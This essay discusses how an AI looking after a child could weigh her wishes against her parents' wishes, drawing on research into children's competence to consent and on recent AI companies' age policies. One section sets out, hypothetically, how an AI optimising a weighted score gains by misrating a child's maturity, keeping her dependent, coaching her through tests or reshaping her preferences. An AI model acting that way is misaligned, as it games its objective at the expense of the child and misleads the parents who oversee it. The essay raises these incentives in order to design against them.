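Children sometimes ask adults not to let them give up. Suppose Ana, who is eleven, loves the violin after a good concert and asks the AI to make her practise until her exam next summer, even if she begs to stop. *Autonomy for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2021) describes the same problem in adults who install an app to limit their own time on social media. Ana's earlier self reduces her later self's freedom if each self has its own claim to decide, but if only the whole person counts, Ana may just be running her own life.

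A schedule that gives more weight to older children makes such a request hard to honour. By next summer Ana will be twelve, and her wish will count for more than it did when she made the promise. The AI shouldn't treat her earlier request as final, but it could remind her of what she said and ask her to wait a week before deciding.

### Testing each child or keeping to common ages

An AI that talks to Ana every day could try to rate her maturity and set the weights accordingly. An unusually thoughtful nine-year-old would get more say than a reckless fifteen-year-old, which seems fairer than going by age. According to *Informed consent instead of assent is appropriate in children* (Hein, De Vries and colleagues, 2015), most Canadian provinces and Switzerland already judge children's competence to consent to medical care individually, while the Netherlands uses a fixed age of 12 for some healthcare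 decisions and Denmark uses 15.

The case for individual ratings depends on their accuracy, and so far they aren't very accurate. Age predicted the Dutch interview's result better than the interview predicted experts' opinions. If you picked one child whom the interview classed as competent and one whom it didn't, the competent child would be older about 90 per cent of the time. If you picked one child whom experts thought competent and one whom they didn't, the competent child would have the higher interview score only about 78 per cent of the time.

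The experts are an unreliable standard. In *Feasibility of an Assessment Tool for Children's Competence to Consent*, a pilot study of 17 children facing a decision about genetic testing, the experts' judgements differed in most cases. People also disagree about the right age. Billick and colleagues describe a study of 120 children having orthopaedic surgery, in which the children and their parents thought that young people could decide for themselves at about 14, while the health professionals put the age at 10.3. In the Dutch research, however, the parents were more generous, and considered more than half of the children who failed the interview competent.

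An AI might eventually do better than a single interview, because it would see how a child copes with hundreds of decisions. *Introducing an adolescent cognitive maturity index* gives some idea of what is possible. The researchers followed 141 children aged 11 to 18 and used tests of self-control, risk-taking and response to emotion to estimate their ages to within about ten months. But estimating a child's age accurately isn't the same as judging whether she is mature for her age, and there is no record like a birth certificate to check that judgment against.

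Even an accurate rating could miss what matters most, which is what the child values. Hein and colleagues point out that a child may understand and reason well while relying on "immature values", goals that she will soon outgrow. For example, an eight-year-old might argue well for spending all the family's savings on a pony. An AI that takes its goals from people would rely on the child's current values.

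Individual ratings would also treat some groups of children differently. In the maturity-index study, boys in advanced puberty scored as less mature than others of their age, so a boy whose voice broke early might have less say than his classmates. In the Dutch research, 74 per cent of children with high IQ scores were competent, against 46 per cent of those with low scores. Giving cleverer children more freedom may reflect their competence accurately, but adults don't get extra votes for intelligence or have to pass a test to keep control of their hobbies.

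Rating Ana's maturity would also reduce her privacy, because the AI would have to treat her sulks, secrets and bad decisions as evidence. If she knew this, she might stop telling it when she was frightened or had done something stupid, which is when she would most need to talk to someone. A record of how immature she was at eleven could embarrass her at thirty.

An AI that judges a child's competence would also have a conflict of interest. Hein and colleagues cite research in which doctors tended to find a child competent if they agreed with the child's decision. In their own study, 75 per cent of the children who chose to join the research were competent, compared with 55 per cent of those who refused, though the difference may just reflect the children's ages. Still, an AI that has supported Ana's violin playing for years could easily take her wish to stop as a sign of immaturity. It would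 also have helped to teach her to make decisions, so in rating her it would be assessing its own teaching. Schools usually send important exams to outside examiners to avoid this problem.

Hein and colleagues recommend a compromise for medical research. From 12 until adulthood, both the child and the parents would have to agree. Children between 10 and 12 could be assessed individually, and older children would need an assessment only if there were a particular reason for doubt. An AI could do something similar by using the same ages for all children in most decisions and referring difficult cases near an age cutoff to a person who isn't responsible for the child's progress. This would lose some accuracy, but not much, because current ratings are poor.

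### How a schedule can reward keeping a child young

If Ana's maturity rating sets the weights and the AI is trying to get the highest weighted score, the AI has an incentive to change the rating. When Ana is eleven, continuing the violin scores 0.25 if the AI rates her as a typical eleven-year-old, and 3.5 if it rates her as no more mature than a five-year-old. If it rates her as mature as a sixteen-year-old, its best option is to let her stop, which scores 0.

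The AI gets its highest score if the child stays immature. It could rate her unfairly, or keep her dependent by solving all her problems before she tries to solve them herself. Parents might not notice, because a helpful AI and one that is holding a child back can look similar for years.

In other cases the AI gains by making Ana seem older. Suppose she wants to spend another hour chatting with the AI every evening, and this scores 9 by her present wish, −3 by her parents' wish and −2 by her projected adult values. The total is −1.4 with the weights for a five-year-old and 6.75 with those for a sixteen-year-old. The AI could coach her to pass the maturity test, or push her into adult responsibilities she isn't ready for. In general, it does better if she counts as mature only when she is easy to please.

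Hastening maturity isn't always bad. Good parents and teachers often do it, for example when they let a child handle her own pocket money. But children who grow up too fast can lose some of the freedom from responsibility that makes childhood good, and a child who has learned to sound mature may not actually be mature.

Using the same ages for every child removes most of this problem, because an AI can't change Ana's birthday. But it can still choose when to act. If the weights in the table change evenly between the ages shown, stopping becomes the preferred option when Ana is about eleven years and four months old. An AI that favours the violin could get her to sign up for two years of orchestra a month before that. Designers could prevent this by reviewing any long commitment when the weights change.

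Designers could also have the AI compare only its current options, with the weights held fixed, so that it gets no credit for a plan that changes the weights. This would stop it from planning to keep Ana immature. But if they trained the AI on the results of many childhoods, it could still learn habits that hold children back.

Under every schedule, an AI would still gain by changing what Ana wants. It would gain more as she got older, since by sixteen her own wish has 80 per cent of the weight. A schedule can move weight to the child at the right time and still reward an AI for changing her preferences in the years before.

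### What AI companies do now

Most current chatbots use eighteen as a fixed cutoff. At the end of 2025, Anthropic required users of its Claude app to be adults, and Character.AI had stopped letting under-18s have open-ended chats with its characters. OpenAI admits teenagers from thirteen, and in December 2025 it published principles for how its models should treat them. The principles put safety first, encourage support from people offline, and call for treating teenagers neither as small children nor as adults.

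These rules mainly protect children. They affect what a chatbot will discuss with a fifteen-year-old, but they don't settle how much her wishes should count against her parents'. In the same month, UNICEF, the UN's children's agency, published the third version of its guidance on AI and children. UNICEF asks governments and companies to protect children's safety and privacy, treat them fairly, support their development and include them in the design of AI. The guidance draws on the Convention and, like the Convention, leaves open how much weight a child's wishes should get.

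Companies also have to find out who is under eighteen, and they can't rely on the date of birth a user enters because a child can type in any date. In January 2026 OpenAI began rolling out a system that estimates whether a ChatGPT user is a minor from signs such as the user's stated age, how long the account has existed and the times of day when the user is active. If the system mistakes an adult for a teenager, the adult can correct it with a selfie or an identity document. This avoids asking everyone for proof of age, but people who want to correct a mistake have to give up some privacy.

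Because age prediction works from behaviour, it may unintentionally measure maturity. ChatGPT could give the adult version to a fifteen-year-old who uses it like an office worker, and the teenage version to a twenty-year-old student who uses it like a schoolboy. If companies later used the same estimates to decide how much a young person's wishes count, they would have introduced individual assessment without deciding to.
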